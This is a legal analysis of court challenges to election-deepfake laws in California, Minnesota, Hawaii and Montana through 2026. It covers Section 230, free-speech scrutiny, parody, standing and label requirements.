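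The order left only the labeling rule for audio-only material in effect. A speaker had to read the label aloud at the beginning and end of a recording, and every two minutes in longer ones. Mendez found that reasonable on its face. It is hard to see what the rule still required, though, because the statute made the spoken label a condition for avoiding the ban, which the state could no longer enforce.

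California did not appeal the injunction. Rickert and the satirical news site The Babylon Bee had brought their own challenge, and Mendez extended the injunction to them. The video platform Rumble and Musk's X Corp. sued over AB 2655, and the court combined all the cases.

### Section 230 and the duties on platforms

Mendez ruled on AB 2655 from the bench on August 5, 2025. The written ruling, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), followed on August 20. Both rest on Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for content their users post.

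Mendez relied on three clauses of Section 230. One bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of what a user has posted. Whether to leave a post up, take it down or attach a notice is a publisher's decision, and AB 2655 let officials and candidates sue platforms that decided wrongly. Another clause protects services that give people tools for restricting content, and Alliance Defending Freedom argues that it rules out the mandatory reporting system. A third overrides state laws that conflict with Section 230.

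Ten months before the ruling, Goldman argued in *Court Enjoins California's Anti-"Political Deepfakes" Law (AB 2839) Because It's Unconstitutional Censorship* that Section 230 blocks every kind of remedy based on other people's content, including an order to remove it. This answers a possible defense of AB 2655, that a platform risked relatively little by guessing wrong because the law offered court orders and no damages.

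Legislators also knew about the Section 230 problem. When the bill was introduced in February 2024, it said that it did not alter anyone's rights under Section 230. Legislators had removed that sentence by March 21, four months before the Harris video. The Senate Judiciary Committee later predicted a Section 230 challenge, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee warned that the federal law might override the bill. The legislature therefore had months to address this defect and chose to accept the risk.

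Committees also foresaw practical difficulties for platforms, which would have to find out for each report whether the person shown was a candidate, when that person's election was, and whether the person had really said the words. Rumble told the court that its users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, that it reviews material by hand, and that it knew of no tool that could identify deceptive content. It counted at least 866 candidates whom the law would cover in the 2026 elections, excluding write-ins.

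The challengers argue that platforms would have removed anything doubtful to stay out of court. Platforms probably would have removed some lawful posts, since AB 2655 imposed no penalty for taking down too much. But the law applied only where a platform knew the content met the definition or recklessly ignored that fact, which would have protected a platform that investigated a report and made an honest mistake.

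The judgment stopped the state from enforcing AB 2655 against X and Rumble. A week later, California agreed not to enforce it against any other online service. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025) names Facebook, Instagram and YouTube as examples. Because of that agreement, Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment.

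### The defence of AB 2839, and the ruling against it

AB 2839 exempted platforms, so Mendez could not resolve the challenge to it under Section 230 and had to decide the free-speech question in full. By then, both sides had submitted expert evidence.

California presented AB 2839 as a law against counterfeits. It argued that the definition covered only content that passed for a genuine recording, so parody fell outside it. The state compared the ban to laws on defamation and fraud. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, filed a supporting brief that compared it to laws against impersonating officials and exploiting a person's likeness. This comparison has some merit, because listeners who hear a claim that a candidate took a bribe can judge its source, while a convincing fake seems to let them watch the bribe happen. Erwin Chemerinsky's 2019 argument for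 AB 730, that deepfakes add nothing to public debate, applies equally well to the fakes that AB 2839 targeted.

The state also responded to the claim that the remedy for false speech is more speech. Its expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for a government to counteract them. They can confuse people about how to vote or lead them not to vote. California cited a robocall in Joe Biden's cloned voice that urged people not to vote in the 2024 New Hampshire primary.

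Mendez accepted much of this. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, August 29, 2025) recognises that deepfakes pose a risk to elections and that the state has a compelling interest in regulating them. Mendez still ruled against the law, and on more grounds than in 2024.

One new ground was viewpoint discrimination, which courts treat as an especially serious form of content regulation. Mendez read AB 2839 as banning fakes that hurt a candidate while allowing fakes that flatter one. But the law covers content likely to harm the prospects of "a candidate", so it could also be read to cover some flattering fakes, since in a two-person race a fake that helps one candidate hurts the other. That reading might have answered the viewpoint objection, but it would have made an already broad law broader. AB 730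 had avoided the objection by covering flattering fakes too.

Mendez also objected that the law had different rules for different speakers. For example, candidates who faked themselves could use a label, but other people who posted a serious fake did not have that option. Broadcasters faced no damages for material they had not created.

The judge also found the comparisons with older laws unconvincing. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed by it, and only the person whose reputation was damaged can sue for defamation. AB 2839 let any viewer sue, even over a repost, without showing that anyone had been harmed. The privacy group conceded in its brief that the law "sweeps more broadly" than the laws it had offered as parallels.

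Mendez then listed narrower alternatives. California could have banned false speech that actually interferes with voting or intimidates voters. It could have banned only checkable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, an area where the legal scholar Eugene Volokh has argued that narrow bans raise fewer problems. It could have let only the injured candidate sue, as AB 730 already did. Or it could have paid for public education and relied on fact-checkers.

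The last of these suggestions has the least evidence behind it. The plaintiffs' expert cited Community Notes, a feature on X in which users write and rate corrections, and Grok, an AI chatbot, as solutions already widely used. Wide use does not show that corrections reach voters before they vote, which was the state's concern. But under strict scrutiny California had to prove that the alternatives would fail, and Mendez found no sign that it had explored them.

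The state fared worse on parody, partly because its position kept shifting. Its lawyers wrote in 2024 that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real, but argued in 2025 that the plaintiffs' humour did not purport to be authentic and so was not covered. When Mendez asked at the hearing whether AB 2839 applied to the Harris video, the state's lawyer took no position, even though Newsom had announced that the law made the video illegal. Mendez took this as evidence that the law was unconstitutionally vague.

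The phrase "electoral prospects" added to the vagueness. Mendez imagined a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might please the candidate's base and repel everyone else, so whether it harms the candidate's prospects depends on who watches it, and its creator would have to predict that before posting.

Mendez went further on the label than he had in 2024. The state again asked for the easier test for campaign disclosures, but he held that compelled statements face strict scrutiny even when they are purely factual, and wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". California offered to give up the type-size rule to save the rest of the label requirement. Mendez refused because, with the ban struck down, the remaining rule would have required labels on jokes but not on fakes meant to deceive. For a similar reason, he also struck down the spoken label requirement,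 which he had left in place in October 2024.

### What remained for the 2026 election

The AB 2839 order stops only California's attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing the law, and only against Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert, although headlines described the law as struck down. AB 2839 relied mainly on private lawsuits for enforcement, and the order does not stop voters or candidates from suing in state court. A state judge would not have to follow Mendez's ruling, though its reasoning would give any defendant a strong argument. No one seems to have brought such a suit.

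On September 19, 2025, the state appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The questions in Alliance Defending Freedom's brief concern only AB 2655, so the state seems to have accepted its loss on AB 2839. California filed its opening brief in January 2026, and the challengers answered in March. Cahill (2026), the law firm representing X, counts eleven outside briefs supporting the challengers. The court seems not to have ruled as of early December 2026.

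The 120-day window for the midterms opened on July 6, 2026, while the state was still bound by its promise not to enforce AB 2655. That promise lapses if the Ninth Circuit sets the judgment aside. The platforms would then revive their free-speech claims. AB 2655 uses the same "reputation or electoral prospects" wording that Mendez found too vague in AB 2839.

No replacement for AB 2839 seems to have taken effect. For the midterms, California had AB 2355's labelling requirement for committees and AB 730's 60-day rule for candidates. An individual with no campaign committee could post an unlabelled fake in July without breaking either law.

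No court has yet ruled on AB 2355, but the August 2025 order gives a future challenger an argument. If every compelled label on political speech faces strict scrutiny, a rule that applies only to committees looks vulnerable. California would rely on *Citizens United*, which applied an easier test to disclaimers on election ads. That defence is stronger for AB 2355 than it was for the parody label, because AB 2355 governs ads from organised campaigns, which already must disclose who paid for them.

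## Minnesota, 2023–2024: a criminal ban and the question of who may challenge it

Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, which carries jail terms, took effect in August 2023 and still applied on November 3, 2026. California's AB 2839 was in force for 15 days before a judge blocked most of it. Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris video, challenged both laws. In Minnesota, judges found that Kohls had shown no injury and that his co-plaintiff had waited too long. They have not ruled on whether the ban is constitutional.

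### The ban of 2023

Minnesota legislators passed the ban in May 2023, nearly a year and a half before the next presidential election. It was the middle part of the Minnesota Legislature's *H.F. No. 1370*. Of the other two parts, one let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and the other made spreading such images a crime. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) object in their complaint that legislators "sandwiched" the election ban between popular measures. Combining the measures may explain some of the votes, because members could not reject the election part alone on final passage.

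The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* covers recordings, images and similar material so realistic that a reasonable person would believe someone said or did something they did not. The material must also depend substantially on technical means, so a human impressionist's performance is not covered. The definition does not mention AI. The person depicted does not have to be a candidate, so a fake endorsement by a pop star could count.

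Spreading a deep fake, or agreeing to spread one, is a crime if the person shown did not consent and the spreader intends to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election. Requiring an intent to injure or influence excludes few people who post about an election, since most of them hope to influence it.

Unlike California's 2019 law, Minnesota's has no exception for labelled fakes, satire or news reporting. It exempts only broadcasters and cable systems that federal law requires to carry a candidate's material. A newsroom that airs a fake to debunk it has to argue that it did not intend to sway the vote.

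The usual maximum penalty is 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. It rises to 364 days and $3,000 if the offender intended to cause violence or bodily harm, and to five years and $10,000 for a second conviction within five years. The attorney general, county and city attorneys, the person shown, and a candidate the fake is likely to injure can also ask a court to stop it.

### What changed before the 2024 election

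In 2024, legislators amended the ban and set July 1 as the start date, four months before the presidential election. A Senate bill from February already contained that date and the harshest new penalty, according to *S.F. No. 3550* (Stangl, 2024), a summary by the Senate's legal staff.

| | 2023 text | From July 1, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the item is a deep fake | Knew, or reasonably should have known | Knew, or recklessly disregarded whether it was |
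| Window | 90 days before an election | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or after absentee voting starts before a primary or general election |
| Extra penalty for state and local candidates | None | Loss of the nomination or office |

Anyone convicted also became ineligible for appointment to various public offices. Candidates for Congress do not forfeit anything, probably because a state cannot add to the qualifications the US Constitution sets for them.

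The amendment added penalties but also made the offence harder to prove, since recklessness is a higher bar than carelessness. The current statute no longer includes the 90-day window before an election, although the federal courts that later considered the law described the change to the window as an expansion. The new window opens when absentee voting begins, 46 days before a vote. For the election on November 3, 2026, the old window would have opened on August 5 and the new one on September 18. A fake posted in late August, after the primary, now seems lawful unless a nominating convention is less than 90 days away.

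Voters may not have noticed any of this. The Minnesota Secretary of State's public guide for that election year, *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024), describes the 90-day window and the "should have known" test, both of which the amendment replaced.

### Kohls v. Ellison: parody and delay

On YouTube, the Harris video had "PARODY" in its title and a notice that sounds or visuals were altered. Elon Musk's post of it on X had neither. Mary Franson, a Minnesota state representative, reposted Musk's version on July 27, 2024, also without a label. On September 27, Kohls and Franson sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, and the county attorney where Franson lives. They asked for a preliminary injunction two weeks later. Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota denied it on January 10, 2025, two months after the election,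 in *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

Both sides were in an odd position on standing. To show that the law threatened him, Kohls had to argue that his joke video of Harris was realistic enough to be covered. Minnesota, though it was defending a ban on deceptive fakes, replied that no reasonable person would believe the video.

Provinzino agreed with the state that Kohls lacked standing. The Supreme Court defines parody as speech that nobody could reasonably take as a statement of fact. Minnesota's ban covers only material that a reasonable person would believe, so it excludes parody even without an explicit exemption. Because Kohls labelled his videos, the law did not threaten him.

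Franson's repost had no label, and Provinzino found that a reasonable person might have believed it. Senator Amy Klobuchar and Governor Gavin Newsom had both treated Musk's post as realistic. Franson therefore had standing, but lost because the request for an injunction came more than 16 months after the law was signed in May 2023. Provinzino reasoned that someone facing urgent harm would have acted sooner, and noted that Kohls had sued California the same day its governor signed AB 2839.

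Franson had also voted for the 2023 law, which made the harm partly self-inflicted. She said she had not understood how broad it was until July 29, 2024, when another legislator posted a reminder about the penalties. Her lawyer added that Minnesota had held no elections in 2023, although it had held state and local elections that year.

In February 2026, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the refusal. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) rejected Franson's argument that any delay should be measured from the 2024 amendment, because the amendment changed the timing and penalties but left the basic prohibition alone. Franson also relied on the rule that even a brief loss of free speech is irreparable harm. Colloton answered that people who bring speech claims must still be reasonably diligent.

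That answer works for Franson, who was sharing fake memes as early as 2021. It would be unfair to someone who took up political deepfakes in 2024, because that person could not have shown in 2023 a real plan to break the law. A challenger risks losing on standing by suing early or on delay by waiting for an election.

A later dispute over another Minnesota law suggests that challengers who delay can still get a law blocked. The law bans software that makes fake nude images. xAI, Musk's AI company, challenged it nearly three months after it was signed and three days before it was to take effect. On July 31, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) cited the *Kohls* ruling on delay and declined to block the law before it took effect. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court temporarily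 blocked it about two months later.

Under the parody ruling, a label can affect whether the ban covers a video, a role that legislators had not given labels. If "PARODY" in a title takes a video outside the ban, a clear notice on a serious fake might do the same, since a viewer who reads it would not be fooled. No court has gone that far. In a petition for rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word appeared only in the title, not in the video itself. This is a fair practical point. Musk's repost did not include the title, so the same clip could be lawful on Kohls's channel and criminal on Franson's account.

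The Eighth Circuit denied the petition. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's case page, *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024, since updated), the district court is now holding the case for possible coordination with X's lawsuit.

### An expert declaration with invented citations

To defend the ban, Ellison had filed declarations on the dangers of deepfakes from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor who studies social media, and Jevin West of the University of Washington. Kohls's lawyers then alleged that Hancock's declaration contained fabricated material.

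Hancock admitted that his declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. He had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help draft it and had not checked the references it supplied. Ellison's office said it had not known about the errors, apologised, and asked to file a corrected version.

Provinzino refused the correction and excluded the whole declaration. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*, the judge accepted that the mistake was innocent and did not fault Hancock for using AI in research. But Hancock had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury and skipped the software check he normally runs on references in academic articles. Provinzino wrote that citing false references "shatters his credibility with this Court". The judge suggested that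 lawyers may now have to ask witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified the results.

The episode embarrassed the state but did not affect the outcome, because the court denied the injunction over delay and the experts had written about free speech. West's declaration stayed in evidence and helped Franson, because the judge quoted his description of deepfakes as "plausibly realistic" when rejecting the state's claim that nobody would believe the Harris video. If the case reaches the constitutional question, Minnesota will need good evidence that fact-checks and replies cannot undo a deepfake's effect, the point on which California's defence failed.

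### X Corp. v. Ellison

X Corp. filed its own challenge on April 23, 2025, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment and conflicted with Section 230. It said the law would criminalise "innocuous, election-related speech, including humor", according to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk's X sues to overturn Minnesota political deepfakes ban*.

Provinzino, who was also the judge in this case, paused the constitutional claims until the Eighth Circuit decided *Kohls* but let the Section 230 claim go ahead, as described in the legal blog post *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). X asked for judgment in August, the same month a California judge ruled in its favor on Section 230.

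On December 2, 2025, Judge Provinzino dismissed the Section 230 claim because X lacked standing. Minnesota's law punishes only those who know that an item is a deepfake, or recklessly disregard whether it is, and who intend to hurt a candidate or influence the election. X had not shown that it met either requirement. It had described itself as a company that leaves moderation largely to its users, through replies and Community Notes. Goldman's *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* quotes the judge calling X "agnostic" about why users post deepfakes. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that X's lawyer conceded the lack of intent at the hearing.

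X also pointed to the part of the ban that covers agreements to spread deepfakes, since every user accepts X's terms of service. Provinzino answered that neither X nor its users agree to those terms in order to spread deepfakes.

The difference from California comes from how the two states wrote their laws. AB 2655 placed duties directly on large platforms, so X could easily show that the law affected it. Minnesota's ban applies to anyone but requires a guilty purpose, which a platform rarely has. X lost the ruling, but the judge's reasoning would help it if a prosecutor ever charged it.

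X then amended its complaint. In September 2026, Ellison asked the court to dismiss the new version, arguing that X still had not shown a credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*). The court does not seem to have ruled on that request by early December.

### In force, but not upheld

Provinzino wrote in January 2025 that a decision on Franson's constitutional claims "will eventually be made", but almost two years later no court had decided them. The challengers are partly to blame, because they agreed to pause the district court case while they appealed. They told the Eighth Circuit that they wanted its guidance on the free-speech question. Colloton replied that the case could probably have come close to a final decision in the meantime.

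The request for a preliminary injunction failed because Kohls lacked standing and Franson had delayed, so the ban's survival is weak evidence that it is valid. Franson can still seek a permanent injunction, for which her delay matters less, and Kohls can offer new evidence of injury.

Minnesota would have some better constitutional arguments than California had. Its law requires intent and does not let every viewer sue. But it allows speakers to be jailed and does not require that a fake be likely to harm anyone. If the Minnesota court followed the California rulings' reasoning, the ban would probably fail. Interpreting the definition to exclude parody makes the law easier to defend, though a federal judge's interpretation of a state statute does not bind Minnesota's courts.

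No prosecution under the ban seems to have become public by early December 2026. Chad Larson, the county attorney whom Franson sued, swore that he was not investigating anyone and had no present plans to threaten anyone with enforcement. Provinzino gave that statement no weight in deciding standing, because Larson could change his mind and had not shown that there was an official policy against enforcement or that the law had long gone unused. Other county attorneys can also bring charges.

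A law that nobody enforces can still discourage speech if the penalty is severe enough. Candidates have the most to lose. A first conviction might bring a state legislator like Franson only a small fine, but it would also cost her the seat. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, predicted in MPR News' *Elon Musk's X social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025) that platforms would remove anything that might plausibly be a deepfake. X's own account of its hands-off moderation gives little sign that it did so, and the December 2025 ruling reduced the incentive to remove such posts.

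There is little direct evidence that the ban silenced anyone. Kohls argued that it would deter people from sharing his videos and reduce his income, but he identified no one who had held back, and users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times. In California, by contrast, the blogger Kelly Chang Rickert had told the court about not sharing the video. Similar testimony from a Minnesotan could give Kohls the evidence of injury that the Eighth Circuit found missing.

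## Hawaii and Montana: two laws courts blocked in 2026

In 2026, federal judges blocked enforcement of Hawaii's and Montana's election deepfake laws on free-speech grounds. Unlike Minnesota's law, both let people publish election deepfakes if they added a prescribed label. Most US laws on the subject work this way, and a label requirement looks easier to defend than a ban.

### What Hawaii's Act 191 prohibited

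Governor Josh Green signed Act 191 in July 2024, about four months before the general election. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces its main provisions. The act barred anyone from recklessly distributing "materially deceptive media", or agreeing with someone else to distribute it, "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or of "changing the voting behavior of voters". Prosecutors did not have to show that a candidate was harmed or that anyone voted differently. Like Minnesota's test of intent, the reference to voting behavior excluded very little.

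Hawaii's law applied only to media that showed a person saying or doing something they had not said or done, convincingly enough that a reasonable viewer or listener would believe it. The media also had to be an "advertisement" made with AI or other digital technology. Hawaii's election code defines an advertisement as almost any communication that identifies a candidate or ballot question and takes a side, so a private citizen's Instagram post could count.

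The window ran from the first working day of February in each even-numbered year through the general election. In 2026 that meant February 2 to November 3, or nine months.

Hawaii's law exempted broadcasters, cable operators and satellite providers unless they had helped make the fake. It also exempted online platforms and streaming services for other people's content unless they knew it was deceptive and intended to deceive a Hawaii resident. It did not exempt satire. The Washington Times (2026), citing the plaintiffs' lawyers, reported that legislators had rejected requests to add a satire exemption.

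Anyone else could avoid the ban with a label stating that the media had been manipulated and showed something that did not occur. On a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. California's AB 2839 had set the same size rule for parodies. Hawaii also required people who edited existing footage to cite the original source.

A first offence was a petty misdemeanor, which in Hawaii carries up to 30 days in jail. A second conviction within five years was a full misdemeanor, and an offender who intended to cause violence or bodily harm committed a felony. The person shown in the fake could sue for damages, and so could any organisation representing voters it was likely to deceive.

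In the Act, legislators called deepfakes a powerful tool for spreading disinformation that could raise political tensions and lead to conflict and violence over elections. The state's experts later told the court that deepfakes can weaken trust in news, lead people to dismiss real evidence, and confuse voters enough to affect whether they vote and for whom.

### Babylon Bee v. Lopez

The Babylon Bee, the satirical site that had also challenged California's laws, and Hawaii resident Dawn O'Brien sued on June 4, 2025, eight months before the next window opened. O'Brien wanted to post AI-generated images of Donald Trump endorsing Green, a Democrat, and of Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels".

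Hawaii replied that the plaintiffs lacked standing, partly because no reasonable viewer would take satire for fact. A similar argument had succeeded against Christopher Kohls in Minnesota, but Judge Shanlyn Park rejected it because people had mistaken Babylon Bee stories for news and O'Brien's planned images closely resembled the governor. Park also applied a Ninth Circuit rule that judges at this stage should accept a challenger's reading of a statute if it is at least arguable. Hawaii's officials had never promised not to enforce the law against the plaintiffs, which made the threat of enforcement credible.

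On the free-speech question, the state conceded that Act 191 regulated speech by subject matter, since it covered only messages about candidates and ballot questions. The state also conceded that the law treated some speakers differently. A television station could air a fake it had not helped to make, while O'Brien could face prosecution for reposting the same fake. Park held that the law discriminated by content and by speaker, and therefore applied strict scrutiny to it.

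Strict scrutiny applied despite the label because, under Ninth Circuit precedent, a state that makes people deliver a particular message is regulating the content of their speech. Even a simple transparency rule faces that test if the speech is not commercial. Park's order does not discuss *Citizens United* and its easier test for disclaimers on election ads, so it is a weaker guide to laws that cover only paid campaign ads. Hawaii's law covered posts by ordinary people and required them to say that their own content was false, which is a heavier demand than naming who paid for an ad.

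Park found no viewpoint discrimination in the wording of Act 191, because the law also covered fakes that help a candidate. But she expected enforcement to be one-sided, since candidates would not sue over fakes that improved their own chances. She overlooked their opponents, who have good reason to complain about a flattering fake and could sue under the Act if it was likely to injure them.

#### Less restrictive alternatives

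Park accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in protecting its elections, though she found no studies in the record supporting the legislature's claim about violence. The state did not deny that it had less restrictive options but argued that they would work less well.

That argument was weakest on voter education. The state's expert agreed that people with better media literacy are more likely to spot a deepfake, and objected only that teaching the electorate takes more resources than a ban. Park answered by citing the Supreme Court's rule that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency". Neither the rule nor the expert's concession addresses a fake that appears three days before a vote, when it is too late to teach voters.

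The evidence on replies and fact-checks was more balanced. As in California, the state's expert testified that convincing fakes spread too fast for corrections to work. The plaintiffs' expert answered that written misinformation has the same advantages, and that fact-checking by large groups of users reduces its spread. Park wrote that "despite the competing evidence", replies appeared to be a workable alternative. She gave little explanation, and a judge deciding a case without a trial is not supposed to weigh conflicting evidence. But Hawaii had the burden of proof, and it would probably have lost on the other alternatives anyway.

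Hawaii already has defamation law and punishes people who knowingly spread false information about when, where or how to vote. The state had argued that much of what Act 191 restricted was defamatory, to show that the Act had many legitimate uses. Park counted this argument against the state because it suggested that existing law could already deal with those fakes. She also found no sign that legislators had considered any alternative before passing the Act.

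#### Vagueness and the permanent injunction

At a hearing in December 2025, the state's lawyer conceded that Act 191 could apply to a direct message that only one person saw. The law did not define "digital technology," so it could cover even the smallest photo edit. Park held that the Act was too broad for these reasons, and that its central standard was unconstitutionally vague. Speakers had to estimate the risk that a post would hurt a candidate or change votes, and officials could judge that risk by their own political preferences.

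Recklessness is not a vague standard in itself. In defamation law, it means ignoring the risk that a statement is untrue. Act 191 also applied it to the risk of changing someone's vote, which is much harder to judge before posting.

*Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, advises legislators to choose less restrictive measures and protect satire. It cites *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), in which the Supreme Court protected a crude parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell. But nobody could reasonably have taken that parody for fact, and Act 191 covered only fakes that a reasonable viewer would believe, so *Hustler* doesn't settle how far a state may restrict a convincing fake.

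Park issued the order on Friday, January 30, 2026, three days before the window was due to open. Because the plaintiffs had sued early, they got a final judgment before the campaign period began and never needed a preliminary injunction. The order permanently bars state officials from enforcing Act 191 and does not limit that protection to the plaintiffs. As with California's AB 2839, private parties could in theory still sue under the Act in state court.

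Hawaii does not seem to have appealed. In May 2026, it agreed to settle and pay more than $118,000 in attorneys' fees, according to the case page for *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez* from Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented the plaintiffs.

### Montana's SB 25: a narrower law made in a year without a general election

Montana legislators worked on their law for longer and further from an election. An interim committee had a draft by July 31, 2024, and the bill, SB 25, followed on December 10. Its sponsor was Senator Janet Ellis, a Democrat. According to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*, the Senate first passed it by 38 votes to 11 and the House by 80 to 17, and all the votes against it came from Republicans. Greg Gianforte, the Republican governor, signed it on May 8, 2025. The law firm Orrick gives its start date as October 1, 2025, thirteen months before the midterms, so a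 rush to beat an election can't easily explain the law's defects.

The Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025) opens with the reasons for the law. It compares a deepfake to a video in which someone speaks under threat, and says a fabricated clip could "irreparably" taint a voter's opinion of a candidate, stay online indefinitely, and put the safety of the person depicted at risk.

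| | Hawaii Act 191 | Montana SB 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | July 2024, about four months before the next general election | May 2025, almost 18 months before the next general election |
| Who had to comply | Almost anyone who distributed covered media | People and groups "working in an official election capacity" who paid for or sponsored covered material |
| State of mind | Reckless | Knew, or should have known, that it was a deepfake |
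| Window | February to the general election in even-numbered years | Within 60 days of the start of voting |
| Satire | No exemption | Exempt, but not defined |
| Label size on video | As large as the largest other text | At least 4% of the picture's height |

Montana's SB 25 required the sponsor of a deepfake of a candidate or party to add a sentence written by the legislature, which stated that AI had significantly edited the item and that it "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". The sentence had to be in bold type of at least 12 points in print ads and spoken for at least eight seconds in audio ads. These rules left much more room for the sponsor's own message than Hawaii's did.

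Montana counts its 60-day window from the start of voting, as Vikki Goodwin wanted Texas to do. It is unclear whether the rule ends when voting begins, because a day in the middle of the voting period is also "within 60 days of" its start. If the rule does end then, an ad mailed in late October would need no label.

Candidates could complain to the Commissioner of Political Practices, the state's campaign regulator. If the commissioner found enough evidence of a violation, the first finding led to civil penalties, the second to a misdemeanor prosecution, and the third to prosecution for a felony punishable by up to two years in prison. Candidates could also sue, and if the harm was continuing, the court had to put the case ahead of all its other business. That priority partly answers the objection California's publishers raised in 2019, although SB 25 set no deadline for a ruling.

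### The flyers and the three complaints

Dan Bartel, a former Republican state senator, is the treasurer of a political committee called Accountability in State Government. In the 2026 primaries, the committee sent flyers attacking three Republican candidates for the legislature. It added pride flags and pronoun buttons to real photographs of two of them, Jennifer Carlson and Eric Albus. According to Drew's *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*, the flyers accused the two of funding a "woke agenda" by voting for a bill of arts and culture grants. Bartel had voted for the same annual bill in 2023. The third flyer criticised a vote for a higher gas tax by showing Llew Jones with a gas pump that charged an "arm" and a "leg".

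All three candidates filed complaints. Carlson filed on April 20, 2026, according to *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, AI Challenge Watch's page tracking the lawsuit. The commissioner, Chris Gallus, sent letters to the committee announcing investigations and setting a deadline for its response. Bartel and the committee sued on May 6.

Carlson defended SB 25 as a modest rule that required only that the sender disclose the change. "The law doesn't even say they can't lie about me", she told Drew. Her description is accurate, and a label on the altered photograph would have told voters something useful. The required label suits the gas pump picture less well. Nobody would think that picture was authentic, so the label would have been a false statement about an obvious joke.

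SB 25's satire exemption might have covered that flyer, but the committee had no quick way to find out. The complaints were still open in July, when the committee asked for a preliminary injunction. Gallus reversed his position on August 20, the day before the hearing. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) describes his declaration, in which he found that the flyers used "humorous or outlandish images" and said he would dismiss all three complaints. The institute, which represents Bartel, accused the state of trying to avoid a ruling.

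However, Monforton and Schulman (2026) had told the court in *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the flyers regularly used "realistic" AI-generated content. Like Kohls in Minnesota, Bartel had to argue that political mockery was convincing enough for the law to cover. The exemption fits some of the three flyers better than others, because a pronoun button on a real photograph is more believable than money pouring from a gas pump.

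Judge Susan Watters held that the promised dismissals did not end the case. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reports that the judge found Bartel's fear of enforcement legitimate because of the complaints and Gallus's handling of them. Bartel planned more ads for the general election, and a new complaint could have restarted the process.

### Why the Montana court saw viewpoint discrimination

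Watters granted the injunction on September 16. The judge accepted that Montana had a compelling interest in protecting elections but found that SB 25 was too loosely tailored to that interest and discriminated by viewpoint as well as content.

The viewpoint problem came from SB 25's definition of a deepfake, which requires that its maker intended either to damage the reputation of the candidate or party shown or to "otherwise deceive a voter". MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) therefore describes the law as a rule for negative ads. A committee that added a pride flag to a candidate's photograph as an attack had to label it, but a committee that added the same flag to please the candidate's supporters could argue that it needed no label because it had no intent to injure.

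The plaintiffs' brief cites *Matal v. Tam* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal rule against registering trademarks that disparage people. Four justices reasoned that a law discriminates by viewpoint if it accepts positive marks and rejects derogatory ones. Montana's best reply is that the words "or otherwise deceive a voter" also cover flattering fakes meant to mislead. But the law covered an attack ad if there was proof of intent to injure a reputation, while it covered a flattering ad only if there was proof of intent to deceive.

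Monforton and Schulman overstate their case when they call SB 25 "even more sweeping and punitive" than the California and Hawaii laws. They have a point about fault and harm, because a sponsor could break Montana's law through carelessness, even if the fake was unlikely to cause harm. But SB 25 exempted satire and applied only to people working in an official election capacity, although it did not define that phrase. A private citizen like O'Brien would probably have had little to fear from it.

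### An injunction for two plaintiffs

The Montana order protects only Bartel and the committee from enforcement of SB 25. Watters relied on *Trump v. CASA* (2025), where the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably have no power to issue universal injunctions, which stop a government from enforcing a policy against anyone. A court may do only what is needed to give each plaintiff complete relief. Extending the order to other campaigns would give Bartel and the committee no additional protection.

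*CASA* concerned a federal policy, but the decision was based on the powers of federal courts, so its reasoning also applies to challenges to state laws. Park's order in Hawaii came seven months after *CASA* and does not mention it. Hawaii could have asked an appeals court to narrow the order but settled instead.

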